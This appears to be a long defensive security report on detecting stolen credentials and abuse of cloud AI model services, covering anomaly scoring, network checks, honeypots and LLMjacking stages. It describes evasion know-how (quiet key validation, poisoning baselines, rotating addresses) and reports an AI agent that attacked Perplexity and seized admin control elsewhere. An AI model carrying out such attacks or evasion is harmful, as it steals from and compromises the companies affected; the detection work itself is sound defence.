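The 20-bit threshold is arbitrary. A defender can instead score the past month's calls, sort them, and choose a threshold that would have produced as many alerts as the staff have time to investigate. How many of those alerts are real depends on how rare attacks are.

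### Odd combinations and isolation forests

Adding up separate scores for each feature misses a call when only the combination of features is unusual. Suppose staff use the `analyst` role by day to send requests of about 8,000 tokens, and a scheduled job uses it at night to send requests of about 500. An 8,000-token request at 3 a.m. would be new for this role, but neither feature would score highly because both the hour and the size are common.

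An isolation forest can find such a call. The software takes a random sample of past calls, often 256, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the pieces in the same way until each call is alone or it reaches a set number of successive splits. These splits form a tree, and the software builds perhaps 100 trees, each from a new sample. Unusual calls end up alone after fewer splits. In the example, a split at 6 a.m. puts the strange request among the night jobs, and a split at 4,000 tokens then separates it from them. After the same two splits, a normal daytime request would still be grouped with many others.

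The score is 2^(-h/c), where *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the call and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 calls. A call that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one isolated after an average of four cuts scores 0.76. Scores close to 1 are the most suspicious.

The method needs no labeled attacks and does not assume that features are independent, but its score does not identify which feature caused it. An investigator who sees 13.3 bits for the model knows what to ask the role's owner, whereas a score of 0.76 shows only that something about the call was unusual. The designer also has to turn categories such as model names into numbers, and the choice of numbers affects which cuts are possible.

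GuardDuty's older detector handles combinations with a variational autoencoder, according to AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity*. This neural network compresses each record into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. After training on normal activity, it rebuilds familiar combinations well and strange ones badly. AWS says the 2021 model could predict whether an action was normal for a user even if the user had never taken it before. AWS also reported over 50% fewer alerts about unusual account activity on average, with over 300% more coverage, but did not say how many of the remaining alerts were real attacks. For AI Protection, AWS mentions only "an anomaly detection machine learning (ML) model", which may or may not be the same type.

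### Comparing an identity with its peers

An analyst's first call to Sonnet hardly warrants an alert if every other analyst calls Sonnet daily. A peer-group comparison therefore scores a call against the usual activity of similar identities as well as the caller's own.

GuardDuty's nearest equivalent is the account profile. In an example from AWS, a user lists the tables and backups of several databases from an unfamiliar network. The finding shows that the user doesn't normally make these calls and that nobody in the account normally uses that network. The second fact rules out the innocent explanation that the user was working from a colleague's usual location.

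The account as a whole can also provide a baseline for call volume. For reads from Amazon's S3 storage, AWS describes three counts over the past 24 hours: one identity's calls to the affected bucket, that identity's calls to all buckets, and all identities' calls to the affected bucket. A defender could make the same counts for models, since a jump in one role's calls to Opus is less unusual on a day when every role's calls to Opus have risen.

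An account is a rough peer group, though, because it may contain nightly jobs, developers and web servers. A company can form better groups by tagging roles according to their work, but someone has to keep the tags correct, and a group of two or three roles gives little evidence of what is typical. Comparison with peers also makes it harder to detect a thief who steals one analyst's credentials and behaves like the other analysts.

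A detector can mix the two sources of history by treating the group's habits as a fixed number of extra calls:

`p = (own calls with this value + m × group's share) / (own calls + m)`

With *m* set to 100, the group's habits and the identity's own history have equal weight once the identity has made 100 calls. After that, its own history counts for more.

### A new identity

A role that the company has just created has no profile. Under add-one smoothing with three categories, its first call scores 1.6 bits, whichever model it uses. After 50 calls to two models, a call to a third model scores 5.7 bits. Two features that have never varied, like those of `claims-summary`, can together reach 20 bits only after about 1,000 calls, so the intruder in record 4 would have gone unnoticed before then.

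It is not entirely clear how GuardDuty behaves during its learning period, which Classmethod gives as 7 to 14 days for both findings. Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026), published a day earlier, describes a test in which an AnomalousModelInvocation finding appeared about ten minutes after the tester switched on AI Protection and sent several prompts. The reasons were an abnormal token volume and activity that GuardDuty had not observed before. GuardDuty was already running in the account, so it may have had a profile from earlier management events. Alternatively, the profile may have been empty, and GuardDuty may have treated everything as new. A company should prepare for either early alerts about harmless calls or two weeks with few alerts.

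Some teams mute alerts for new identities until the learning period ends. This is risky because intruders create identities too. In the 2024 case that Wiz described, a two-week mute would have suppressed any early alerts about the IAM users that the attacker created.

Starting a new role with its group's baseline works better. If 70% of the group's calls go to Haiku and one in 10,000 goes to Opus, the formula above gives the new role's first call 0.5 bits if it goes to Haiku and 13.3 bits if it goes to Opus. In an account where nobody uses models, even the first model call is unusual. The drawback is that a user created by an intruder also gets the group's baseline, so it will look normal if it calls Haiku the way the group does. A defender can cover that gap by checking who created the identity, which doesn't depend on a baseline.

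### A switch to a new model

Normal behavior changes over time, which statisticians call drift, and a model release can change it suddenly. Elastic lists the adoption of a new foundation model as a routine cause of false alarms for its rule that detects newly enabled models. A baseline is prone to false alarms for the same reason.

If `analyst` switches to a newly released model after its 10,000 calls, the first call scores 13.3 bits. That is under the threshold, but developers often update the client library at the same time, and the two changes together score 26.6 bits, which is over it. If ten roles make both changes in the same week, the company gets at least ten alerts. The score for using the new model also falls slowly, dropping below 5 bits only after 322 calls. Until then, even a slightly unusual value in another feature adds to an already raised total.

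One remedy is to give older calls less weight. If the role makes 1,000 calls a week and the detector halves the weight of old calls every week, the effective history levels off at about 2,000 calls, and a new model becomes normal much sooner. But an unfamiliar model then scores 11 bits instead of 13.3, and a quarterly job looks new every time it runs, because 13 weeks of halving reduce the weight of its 50 calls to less than a hundredth of one call.

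A planned exception leaves a narrower gap in detection. Whoever approves the new model can add it to the approved list and set the detector to ignore the model feature for the named roles during the first weeks. The detector still scores the network, user agent and API. During that time, a thief who requests the new model from a familiar network won't stand out.

GuardDuty customers can approximate this with suppression rules, which hide findings that match a filter. Since April 2026, these filters can use any field of a finding, according to AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*. But filtering on the new model's name alone is dangerous. In Classmethod's sample, the unfamiliar model and the unfamiliar network appeared in the same finding, so that filter would have hidden both.

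### An agent with an uneven load

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to work through a task in many steps, calling the model at each one. The number of calls it makes depends on the work it receives. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, a rule for detecting large numbers of calls to one model, warns that agents, evaluations and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold".

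Suppose an agent makes 50, 60, 100, 200, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 calls on the seven days of a week. The median is 200 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 150, so the busiest day has a modified z-score of 21.6, far above the cutoff of 3.5. The company would get an alert on every busy day, and the staff would soon learn to ignore them.

The usual remedy is to score the logarithm of the count, so that the detector measures ratios instead of differences. The busiest day then scores 1.8, which is unremarkable. However, this also permits a very wide range of activity. The agent's identity would have to make more than 100,000 calls in a day to score above 3.5. A thief who used its credentials for 20,000 calls, four times the agent's busiest day, would not trigger a volume alert.

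A better baseline uses a quantity that stays steady when the load changes, such as calls per task. If the agent normally makes about 40 calls per claim, 5,000 calls are normal on a day with 125 claims but need an explanation on a day with ten. The cloud's audit log doesn't contain the number of claims, so the company has to record it in its own software and match the two sets of records.

Some detectors track how an agent uses tools, the functions that a model can ask a program to run. One machine-learning rule in detection.fyi's *domain genai* collection counts the model responses that request tools in a 15-minute period and compares the count with the caller's own history. Another looks for a tool the caller rarely uses. A high count may come from an agent stuck in a loop, so an investigator can't assume theft. The company would still want to stop the loop, which can be as expensive as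 theft.

AWS's requirement for other unusual signals suits an agent whose workload varies, because its servers and software may stay the same on quiet and busy days. When spending rises without other unusual signals, AWS points to its budget tools, which can apply a restrictive policy to an identity once spending passes a limit. This caps the loss whether or not the caller is authorized, but it can also shut down the agent when the company needs it most.

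### An attacker who was there first

Everything so far assumes that the history contains no unauthorized activity. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs* explains that GuardDuty examines only activity that starts after someone enables it. If a thief is already using an account at that point, the detector learns the thief's activity as part of what is normal.

Suppose a thief makes 500 of the 10,000 calls recorded for `claims-summary` during the learning period, all from one outside network and with one unfamiliar client. The network and the client then score 4.3 bits each instead of 13.3, for a total of 8.6, and the thief stays under the threshold indefinitely. The token score is harder to distort, because even if all 500 requests had 9,000 tokens, the median and MAD would hardly change and the next such request would still score above 30. But the example detector would raise no alert, because it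 counts size only when the other features exceed 10 bits, a condition that prevents false alarms about long medical files.

The usual remedy is to clean up before learning begins. The company can search the 90 days of free CloudTrail history, list the networks, clients and models that each identity has used, and ask the owners to identify anything they don't recognize. It can also replace long-term keys and end existing sessions on the first day, so that a thief with an old credential loses access before the baseline forms. Both steps take work, and replacing keys will break any forgotten program that still uses an old one. Replacing keys also fails if the thief can read the new key from the same compromised server.

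The company needs its own logs for this review because, according to AWS, GuardDuty analyzes the data it receives in near real time and then discards it. If an investigator later learns that a thief was active in the first week, GuardDuty will have no copy of that week's calls.

A patient intruder can also shift a clean baseline. A detector that keeps learning will come to treat changes as normal if they are small enough, and traffic that grows by 10% a week is about 140 times larger after a year. To catch this, a defender can keep a copy of the baseline from six months earlier and compare current activity with both versions. Legitimate projects that have grown since then will also stand out against the older copy, so someone has to review and approve each difference.

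## Unfamiliar sources: what location and network reveal

The example detector treats the source address as one feature among several. A defender can also check three facts about the address that don't depend on past calls: whether the company owns it, who runs its network, and whether it belongs to the server that should hold the credential. Record 4, the intruder's call as `claims-summary`, fails all three checks. Many calls fail only some of them, because "external" can mean three things.

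### What "external" can mean

A source can be outside the company's private network (the addresses and private connections the company controls), outside the places from which the identity normally calls, or outside the machine that received a temporary credential. The table applies these three tests to five cases at the insurance company.

| Call | Outside the company's network? | Outside the identity's usual places? | Outside the credential's machine? |
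|---|---|---|---|
| Record 4: an intruder uses `claims-summary` from a rented server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An analyst works from a hotel | Yes | Yes | Not tied to a machine |
| A contractor calls from the same home address every day | Yes | No | Not tied to a machine |
| An intruder copies the `claims-summary` credential to another of the insurer's servers | No | Possibly | Yes |
| An intruder calls from the claims server itself | No | No | No |

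No test of location can catch the last case.

### Outside the company's network

The simplest check compares `sourceIPAddress` with a list of the company's own addresses. It works even on a new role's first call.

The field doesn't always contain a public address. When another AWS service makes a call for the company, the field may contain that service's name. When a call arrives through a VPC endpoint, the field contains a private address such as 10.0.4.17, and the record also has a `vpcEndpointId`. Different companies use the same private addresses, so a query should check that the endpoint's ID is one of the company's own.

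The company can also make AWS refuse outside calls:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "NotIpAddressIfExists":
      { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24" },
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists":
      { "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0a1b2c3d" },
    "BoolIfExists":
      { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

AWS denies a call only when it comes from outside the office range, doesn't use the company's endpoint, and isn't made by an AWS service on the caller's behalf. A call through an endpoint has no public address to test, so the policy's conditions end in `IfExists`, which counts a missing value as a match. Under this policy, the call in record 4 would fail with an `AccessDenied` error, which the query for refused calls would catch.

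Azure has similar controls. Microsoft recommends network rules that admit only applications from allowed networks. It also recommends Private Link, which connects a customer's virtual network to Azure services without using a public address at either end.

These controls stop a thief who has only the credential. They also stop an analyst who works from a hotel without the company's VPN, an encrypted connection that sends a laptop's traffic through the company's network. Requiring the VPN solves that problem, but a thief who also has the analyst's VPN login then appears to be on the company's network.

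### Outside an identity's usual places

Some companies can't list every legitimate address because they have remote staff or outside contractors. They can instead look up each address's location and network and compare them with those the identity has used before.

A network-owner lookup uses public routing data to match an address to an autonomous system number (ASN), the number under which an organization announces its blocks of addresses to the rest of the internet. The lookup is less useful for large cloud companies, because millions of unrelated customers share their ASNs. If `claims-summary` normally calls from a server on AWS, a call from a thief's rented AWS server will show the same network owner.

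Geolocation estimates an IP address's location from registration records and network measurements. The country is usually right, but the city often isn't, partly because mobile carriers send customers' traffic through distant gateways. Elastic's *Unusual City For a GCP Event* (2025) describes a machine-learning rule that detects Google Cloud activity from a city that is unusual for that type of action. The rule may therefore miss a thief who calls a model from a city where other employees often do so, even if the credential's owner has never been there. Elastic rates the alert low, with a risk score of 21, and notes that manual troubleshooting can trigger it.

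Impossible travel is a test of whether one person could have made two calls from different places:

`speed = distance between the locations / time between the calls`

Suppose someone uses the `analyst` role from Chicago at 9:00 and from Frankfurt at 10:30, both in Chicago time. The cities are about 7,000 km apart, so the person would have had to travel at nearly 4,700 km/h. Airliners fly at about 900 km/h, and a detector might use a limit of 1,000 km/h. It also needs a minimum distance, perhaps 500 km, because two calls a second apart would otherwise exceed the speed limit whenever geolocation put them in neighboring towns.

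The test works only if the owner and the thief are active at around the same time. If the analyst stops at 18:00 and the Frankfurt call comes at 4:00 the next morning, the implied speed is only 700 km/h. The test also suits people better than programs, since one program can run in Virginia and Ireland at once. When several analysts share a role, the detector has to compare sessions belonging to the same person.

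GuardDuty has a related Medium-severity finding for AWS customers that reports when one IAM user successfully logs in to the console from several parts of the world at around the same time. It covers only console logins, so a thief who calls a model with a stolen key won't trigger it.

Microsoft lists geographic anomalies and impossible travel among the ready-made detections in Sentinel, its log-analysis product. Sentinel compares people's sign-ins with their AI calls, so it can detect when an employee signs in from Chicago while a model call under the same name comes from Frankfurt. Azure masks the last part of the IP address, but the rest is usually enough to estimate the country and network owner. The masking prevents an exact address match, and calls made with an Azure API key don't identify a user, so Sentinel can't match them to sign-ins.

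### Outside the machine that received the credential

On AWS, a program on a virtual server usually gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, which it queries at a local address. Since AWS issued the credentials for that server, their use anywhere else is suspicious, even without a record of the role's past calls.

GuardDuty detects when credentials issued to EC2 (Amazon's virtual servers), ECS (its container service) or Lambda (its service for running short programs) are used elsewhere. One group of findings covers calls from addresses outside AWS. Another covers EC2 and ECS credentials used from an address or VPC endpoint belonging to a different AWS account. GuardDuty rates all these findings High by default, but lowers the severity to Medium if the call comes from an affiliated account (one under the same GuardDuty administrator).

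AWS lists CloudTrail management events and S3 data events as the sources for these findings. Common model calls on `bedrock-runtime` are management events, so the findings appear to cover them. Invocations on `bedrock-mantle` are Bedrock data events, so the findings may not cover them. A thief who takes a server's credentials may also use them for other AWS services, and those calls can still trigger a finding.

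By AWS's definitions, copying a credential from one server to another in the same account triggers none of these findings. A defender can check for this in CloudTrail, where the session name for an EC2 server's role is the server's ID, such as `i-0a1b2c3d`. The defender can use that ID to look up the server's IP address and compare it with the source address of each call. The comparison fails if both servers reach AWS through a shared gateway, because the log then shows the gateway's address for both.

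Legitimate network designs can also trigger these findings. Some companies send cloud traffic through a gateway in their own building, and others send the traffic of many AWS accounts through one central account. AWS recommends suppression rules for these cases. For EC2, the rule matches both the finding type and the expected address range or account. For ECS credentials used from another AWS account, the suggested rule matches only the finding type, which would also hide a real theft, so adding the expected account's number is safer.

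GuardDuty also stops reporting a remote source after continued activity from it, because its model then classifies that source as expected. AWS doesn't specify how long this takes. If a team doesn't read the first finding, it may get no more findings about a thief who keeps using the same server.

None of this helps with long-term keys, including long-term Bedrock API keys, because they don't belong to any machine. Replacing them with roles therefore gives a defender another way to detect theft, and also makes stolen credentials expire sooner.

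### Ready-made alerts from Microsoft, Google and others

A detector can raise some alerts from the caller's network address alone. For example, Tor is a network that hides the origin of traffic by passing it through several computers, the last of which is called the exit node. The Tor Project publishes the addresses of exit nodes, so a detector can check whether a caller's address is among them.

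Microsoft's Defender for Cloud has an alert for access to AI services from the Tor network, named `AI.Azure_AccessFromAnonymizedIP`. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by MITRE, says the alert only partially covers attackers' use of chained proxies, which are computers that forward traffic to hide its source. Attackers can use many proxies that aren't part of Tor. Another Microsoft alert, `AI.Azure_AccessFromSuspiciousUserAgent`, uses the company's threat intelligence to identify client software associated with attempts to abuse AI resources.

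Google Cloud's Security Command Center has a log-based finding called "New Geography for AI Service." Google Cloud's *Persistence* explains the general version, which covers any user or service account that calls from an anomalous location, estimated from the caller's IP address. The general version isn't available to customers who activate Security Command Center only for individual projects. Customers should also check which logs the AI version needs, because Google's record of model calls is off by default.

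Companies that use more than one cloud can buy similar alerts from other vendors. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI model usage from a Tor exit node* describes an alert that works with AWS or Google Cloud audit logs. A single model call can trigger it, and Palo Alto Networks rates it High. AWS gives a Medium rating to GuardDuty's finding for Tor calls that list or describe resources. The higher rating makes sense for most companies, since few would run a production model client through Tor.

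### Innocent reasons for a new source

VPNs cause many false alarms. An employee who switches on a consumer VPN can appear to move from Chicago to Amsterdam within seconds, which triggers an impossible-travel alert. Some company VPNs carry only traffic for internal systems, so the same laptop appears under the company's address in one log and a home address in another. Travel causes similar alerts, but an investigator can usually resolve them by asking the employee through a channel an intruder is unlikely to control, such as a phone call.

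Build servers, which test and package a company's software automatically, are harder to judge. A hosted build service may start each job on a new machine, so the address changes every time, and the network belongs to a cloud company that a thief could also rent from. If the build service uses its own signed identity token to take on an AWS role, CloudTrail records an `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` event that can identify the code repository. Checking the repository is more reliable than learning thousands of addresses.

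An outside vendor that calls models for the company may also move to new servers. Many vendors publish their addresses, so the company can update its list automatically. A match with the list shows only that a call came through the vendor, which may have thousands of other customers.

Investigators can also check whether the new source has replaced the old one. Calls from the old addresses normally stop when a vendor moves a job, but if a thief has copied a key, the owner usually keeps calling from the old address while the thief calls from another. A gradual move can still look like theft for a few days, and the theft of a forgotten key can look like a move because the owner no longer uses it.

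An attacker can choose a source that looks ordinary, for example by renting an address in the owner's country or calling from a server the company already trusts. The attacker can also change addresses so often that no single one stands out.

### The attack on Perplexity

In October and November 2026, an AI agent attacked Perplexity, the AI search company, from many changing addresses. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes the attack using Perplexity's own account of it. The attacker wanted cloud credentials for access to models on Bedrock. The agent obtained none, so Bedrock's logs would not have revealed the attack. The evidence was in Perplexity's application logs and in CloudTrail's records of file storage.

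The attacker created a few disposable accounts in late October and probed quietly. On November 2, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Markovic reports more than 200 requests per second, which must be a brief peak, since the average over the 13 minutes is about 62. Two 15-minute bursts of about 9,300 and 12,700 requests followed the next day. Over the whole campaign, the attacker used about 290 proxy addresses and more than 40 email accounts. The probing ended less than a week after the first burst.

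If the agent had divided the 48,000 requests evenly among 290 addresses, each address would have sent about 13 a minute. An ordinary visitor's browser can exceed that while loading one page. Divided evenly among 40 accounts, the requests would have averaged about 92 a minute per account, so a limit per account would have restricted the agent more than a limit per address. The attacker could have weakened that limit too by registering more accounts.

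Several signals did not depend on the sending address. One was total volume, since the service received the whole burst no matter how many addresses sent it. Another was the age of the accounts. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026), a secondhand summary, reports that the activity was noticed on November 2, when newly registered accounts began probing features that fetch content from external URLs. It also reports that the burst was aimed at 28,000 candidate endpoints, whereas a normal customer has no reason to try thousands of functions in a few minutes.

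The agent tried to make Perplexity's servers contact the cloud metadata service and return the credentials it provides. Almost no legitimate customer would ask the servers to contact that service, so a single such request justifies an alert wherever it comes from.

The failed storage lookups show how a defender can detect a slower search. Over 14 hours, CloudTrail recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 different file names. At about four lookups a minute, the search was slow enough to pass many rate limits, but the agent tried almost every name only once. A working program usually requests files that exist, often the same ones repeatedly. Counting the different missing file names for each storage bucket would have exposed the search without using the caller's address.

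This method works only if the requests are logged. CloudTrail doesn't log data events, such as requests for individual S3 files, by default, so Perplexity had presumably turned that logging on. Even with logging on, the source would have looked normal if the lookups had passed through one of Perplexity's own programs, because CloudTrail would have recorded that program's role and address.

According to Perplexity, its agent platform, Perplexity Computer, detected the attack by flagging the probing in the application logs and alerting the security team. Other controls blocked the attack without anyone having to notice it. They checked the web addresses that Perplexity's servers were asked to contact and whether each request was authorized. Perplexity sells the product it credits with the detection, and its account doesn't show whether a simple alert on total traffic would have worked as quickly.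 If November 2 was the first alert, the quiet probing in late October went unnoticed for days, but the controls prevented any harm.

Detection was still useful because it let Perplexity warn two other targets. While the attack was under way, Perplexity's staff found the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were publicly accessible, and used the files to identify both companies. At one of them, the agent had found a working access token in old code history and used it to take administrative control of a customer's workspace. Authorization checks like those that protected Perplexity accept valid tokens, so they might not have stopped that intrusion.

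An attacker who keeps changing IP addresses can make a stolen token easier to detect, because use from dozens of networks in a day looks very different from the owner's normal activity. Changing addresses is more effective for anonymous requests, which blend in with those of other visitors.

### Endpoints that require no credential

All of these methods depend on telling approved callers from unapproved ones by their credentials or addresses. But some model servers accept requests from anyone who finds them. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, has no authentication by default. If its owner exposes it to the internet without adding it, a detector has no caller identities to match with usual locations.

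Researchers study this traffic with honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot that imitates Ollama without running a model. They ran four copies for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. At each location, one copy gave fixed answers, while the other remembered earlier requests and could handle simple tasks such as arithmetic.

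The four copies of the honeypot recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, but the traffic was very uneven. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single copy, more than a fifth of the total, while the median address sent only two or three to each copy it contacted. About 65% of addresses contacted only one copy, and 8% contacted all four. A blocklist built from one copy's traffic would have missed many of the addresses that reached the others.

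About 79% of the interactions were only requests for information, such as which models were available. Another 56,063 requests were attempts to use a model. About three quarters of the prompts were arithmetic problems, instructions to repeat or reverse text, or greetings. The senders were probably checking whether a model worked. The honeypot couldn't do real work, so the study can't show how much strangers would use a working server for free.

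Elzer and colleagues count an interaction as an attack only if it goes beyond routine scanning, such as an attempt to read files containing credentials, run cryptocurrency-mining software, or exhaust the server's resources. They make this distinction because search engines for internet-connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, also scan servers routinely. They give examples and some counts of attacks but no total, so the figure of 290,887 measures interest in open servers rather than attempts to harm them.

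The security company Pillar Security uses a less clear measure. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report 35,000 "attack sessions" against its honeypot between December 2025 and January 2026, but don't define the term. If it includes routine scans, the total can't be compared with counts of confirmed attempts to misuse a model. The daily average is also uncertain. Cohen and Fogel report 972 sessions a day, which implies a period of 36 days, but they give the period as 40 days, which would mean 875 a day.

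The 35,000 sessions came from several groups of attackers, not only Operation Bizarre Bazaar, Pillar's name for a scheme to find open model servers, test them, and resell access through a marketplace called silver.inc. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Pillar found no confirmed link between the two.

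Cohen and Fogel argue that the sustained volume shows systematic targeting rather than opportunistic scanning. Volume alone is weak evidence, since one persistent address produced over a fifth of the traffic in *OllamaDrama*. The timing is more informative. Tests connected with silver.inc came, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning activity. A company that accidentally exposes a model server may therefore have only hours to fix the mistake.

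Pillar recommends blocking the 256-address range that silver.inc used and, for the separate campaign, the ranges of an entire ASN. The narrow block takes little effort but stops working when the operator moves, while the broad one may block legitimate customers of that network. Requiring a credential is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's address, and defenders can count the refused calls. Pillar suggests alerting on placeholder keys such as `sk-test` and `dev-key`, which visitors to its honeypot tried and a properly configured client should never send.

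## Stolen credentials and the traces they leave at each stage

A thief who finds a key usually tests whether it works and which models it can run before using it heavily. The thief may then enable more models before running up charges or selling the access. Most of these steps leave records in the owner's logs, so a defender has a chance to stop the theft while it has cost almost nothing. The security company Sysdig described much of this sequence in the May 2024 report that coined the term "LLMjacking".

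### Sysdig's 2024 case

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who copied cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They used a script that could check credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI, without sending any genuine prompts.

On Bedrock, the attackers sent an `InvokeModel` request for Claude 2 with the maximum answer length set to −1 tokens. The request was certain to fail, but the error depended on the credential. A credential without access to the model would have produced `AccessDenied`. AWS returned `ValidationException` instead, which showed the attackers that the credential had permission, that the owner had enabled the model, and that only the length was wrong. The request did not run the model or add to the bill.

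CloudTrail recorded the failed request with the IAM user's name, the source address and the error message `max_tokens_to_sample: range: 1..1,000,000`. The message means the requested length was outside the permitted range, but the record doesn't include that length. The record also has `readOnly: true`, while AWS's sample has `false`, which is another reason to leave that field out of a search.

Sysdig published a rule for Falco, an open-source detection tool, that raises a warning whenever an `InvokeModel` call ends in `ValidationException`. A developer could produce the same error by mistake when moving a program to Bedrock, because some software libraries use −1 to mean "no limit". The developer's program will probably repeat the error from a known address until someone fixes the setting, while a thief needs to run the test only once. The rule covers only `InvokeModel`, so it misses the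 same test sent through `Converse`.

Brucato put the worst-case cost at about $46,000 a day. The calculation assumes that a thief uses the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

`500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080`

This is an estimate based on 2024 quotas and prices, not an actual bill. A thief who used the full quota would also block the owner's calls, so unexplained rate-limit errors can be a sign of theft.

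### The stages and their records

The table lists the AWS events for each stage and the innocent activity that produces the same records. Thieves can skip stages or change their order.

| Stage | What AWS logs | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Usually nothing; `GetObject` for a key in an S3 file, if data events are on | Ordinary visitors downloading the file |
| Validation | `GetCallerIdentity`, then a tiny or invalid model call | Deployment software starting up, or a health check |
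| Listing models | `ListFoundationModels`, `ListInferenceProfiles` | A developer choosing a model |
| Checking the logging | `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | A compliance scanner |
| Activation | `PutUseCaseForModelAccess` and related events; new users and keys | A team adopting a new model |
| Bulk use or resale | Many `InvokeModel` or `Converse` calls | A product launch, a batch job or a model evaluation |

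Azure and Google Cloud don't log model calls by default, so the tests and even the bulk use may leave no audit record.

### Exposure

Attackers often steal credentials from places the cloud's audit log doesn't cover, such as public code repositories. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 10, 2026 retest of 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public over the previous four years. Of these, 88% still worked, and 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account. Every key had worked when Truffle's scanners first found it, so the 88% measures how seldom owners revoke leaked keys, not how many leaked keys work in the first place.

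Gateways are another source of stolen credentials, because one gateway can hold keys for several AI providers. Wiz tested 3,074 exposed gateways running LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, and 294 accepted the example administrator key `sk-1234`, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

A defender can detect exposure with a decoy credential, which has no legitimate use and raises an alert when anyone tries it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes placing such credentials on honeypots, in files that looked like ordinary configuration. Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of these credentials. On August 29, one machine took 17 sets of credentials, and within ten seconds they appeared in requests for the cheapest generative model on Bedrock. Decoys raise few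 false alarms, though a curious employee or a researcher could still set one off. They also detect only thieves who look where the defender has put the decoys.

*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes a larger test by researchers at Stony Brook University. They left working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 container images (ready-to-run software packages) on eight public registries, without advertising them. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks until someone spent the whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer was ready.

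Nobody can revoke a key by hand in eight seconds, so a defender should expect an attacker's first test to succeed if the key has permission. The OpenAI result also means that a week without suspicious activity after a leak doesn't make the key safe to keep.

A test in the owner's log may come from a well-meaning stranger rather than a thief. When Truffle retested its keys, it also looked up each one's age and policies and the account's budgets and spending in the previous month. A thief valuing a key would want much the same information. The alert is still useful, because a stranger can test a key only after it has leaked. The defender should revoke the key in either case, and identifying the caller matters mainly for deciding how much of the account to investigate.

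### Datadog's study of quiet tests

*Beyond valid credentials*, an October 2026 study by Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring software company, examines how thieves test AWS keys for Bedrock access. The testing tools work in several steps, according to a summary by the Mastodon account O RLY CYBER (2026).

First, a tool calls `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns the account number and the name of the user or role behind a key. Any valid AWS credential can be used for this call, even one with no other permissions, so the response shows whether the key works. The tool then calls `ListFoundationModels` and `ListInferenceProfiles` in several regions. An inference profile is a Bedrock setting that names a model and the regions where AWS may run it.

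Next, the tool sends a model a minimal prompt, often just "ping", and limits the answer to four tokens. Datadog found that thieves prefer `Converse` to `InvokeModel` for this test. `Converse` accepts the same format for models from different companies, so a tool needs only one kind of test. Some tools look specifically for Anthropic's Claude models, and some call `GetCredits`, a billing function, to estimate how much the account is worth.

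Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* found a similar order of steps by leaking real AWS keys on public platforms. Automated programs picked up the keys, checked their permissions, listed the models and tried to run them.

These tests are too small to trigger most volume alarms. Suppose the insurance company has an IAM user called `chat-widget`, whose long-term key runs the chat window on its website. The key makes about 4,000 calls a day to Haiku 5.5 in `us-east-1`, which the approved list allows. After a developer publishes the key by mistake, CloudTrail records the following:

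| Time | Function | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:12:04 | `GetCallerIdentity` | `us-east-1` | Success |
| 03:12:05 | `ListFoundationModels` | `us-east-1` | Success |
| 03:12:05 | `ListInferenceProfiles` | `us-east-1` | Success |
| 03:12:06 | `ListFoundationModels` | `us-west-2` | Success |
| 03:12:06 | `ListInferenceProfiles` | `us-west-2` | Success |
| 03:12:07 | `Converse`, Haiku 5.5 | `us-east-1` | Success |

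One extra model call raises the day's total by 0.025%. If output tokens cost $25 per million, a four-token answer costs a hundredth of a cent. An alarm on average tokens per call won't go off either, since such a short answer lowers the average. Checking the call against the approved list also finds nothing wrong, because its identity, model and region are all on the list.

The order of the calls is much more unusual than their number. The chat program has the model's name in its settings, so it never needs to list models, let alone list them in a region it doesn't use. A defender who searches only `us-east-1` will see half of the listing, so the search should combine all regions.

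### Elastic's rule for listing followed by invocation

Elastic's rule, which detects model listing followed by invocation with a long-term key, would raise an alert on the last record above. For signed calls, the log includes a public ID that begins with `AKIA` for a long-term key and `ASIA` for a temporary credential. Calls with a Bedrock API key have no such ID, so the defender has to use the bearer mark and the identity type.

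The rule requires both events because each is common on its own. Developers list models whenever they compare them, and every working program built on the service calls a model.

The thief that hrbrmstr observed may have skipped the listing, in which case the rule would have missed the test. A query that looks back one hour also won't connect the two events if a seller lists the models today and a buyer makes the first call three weeks later.

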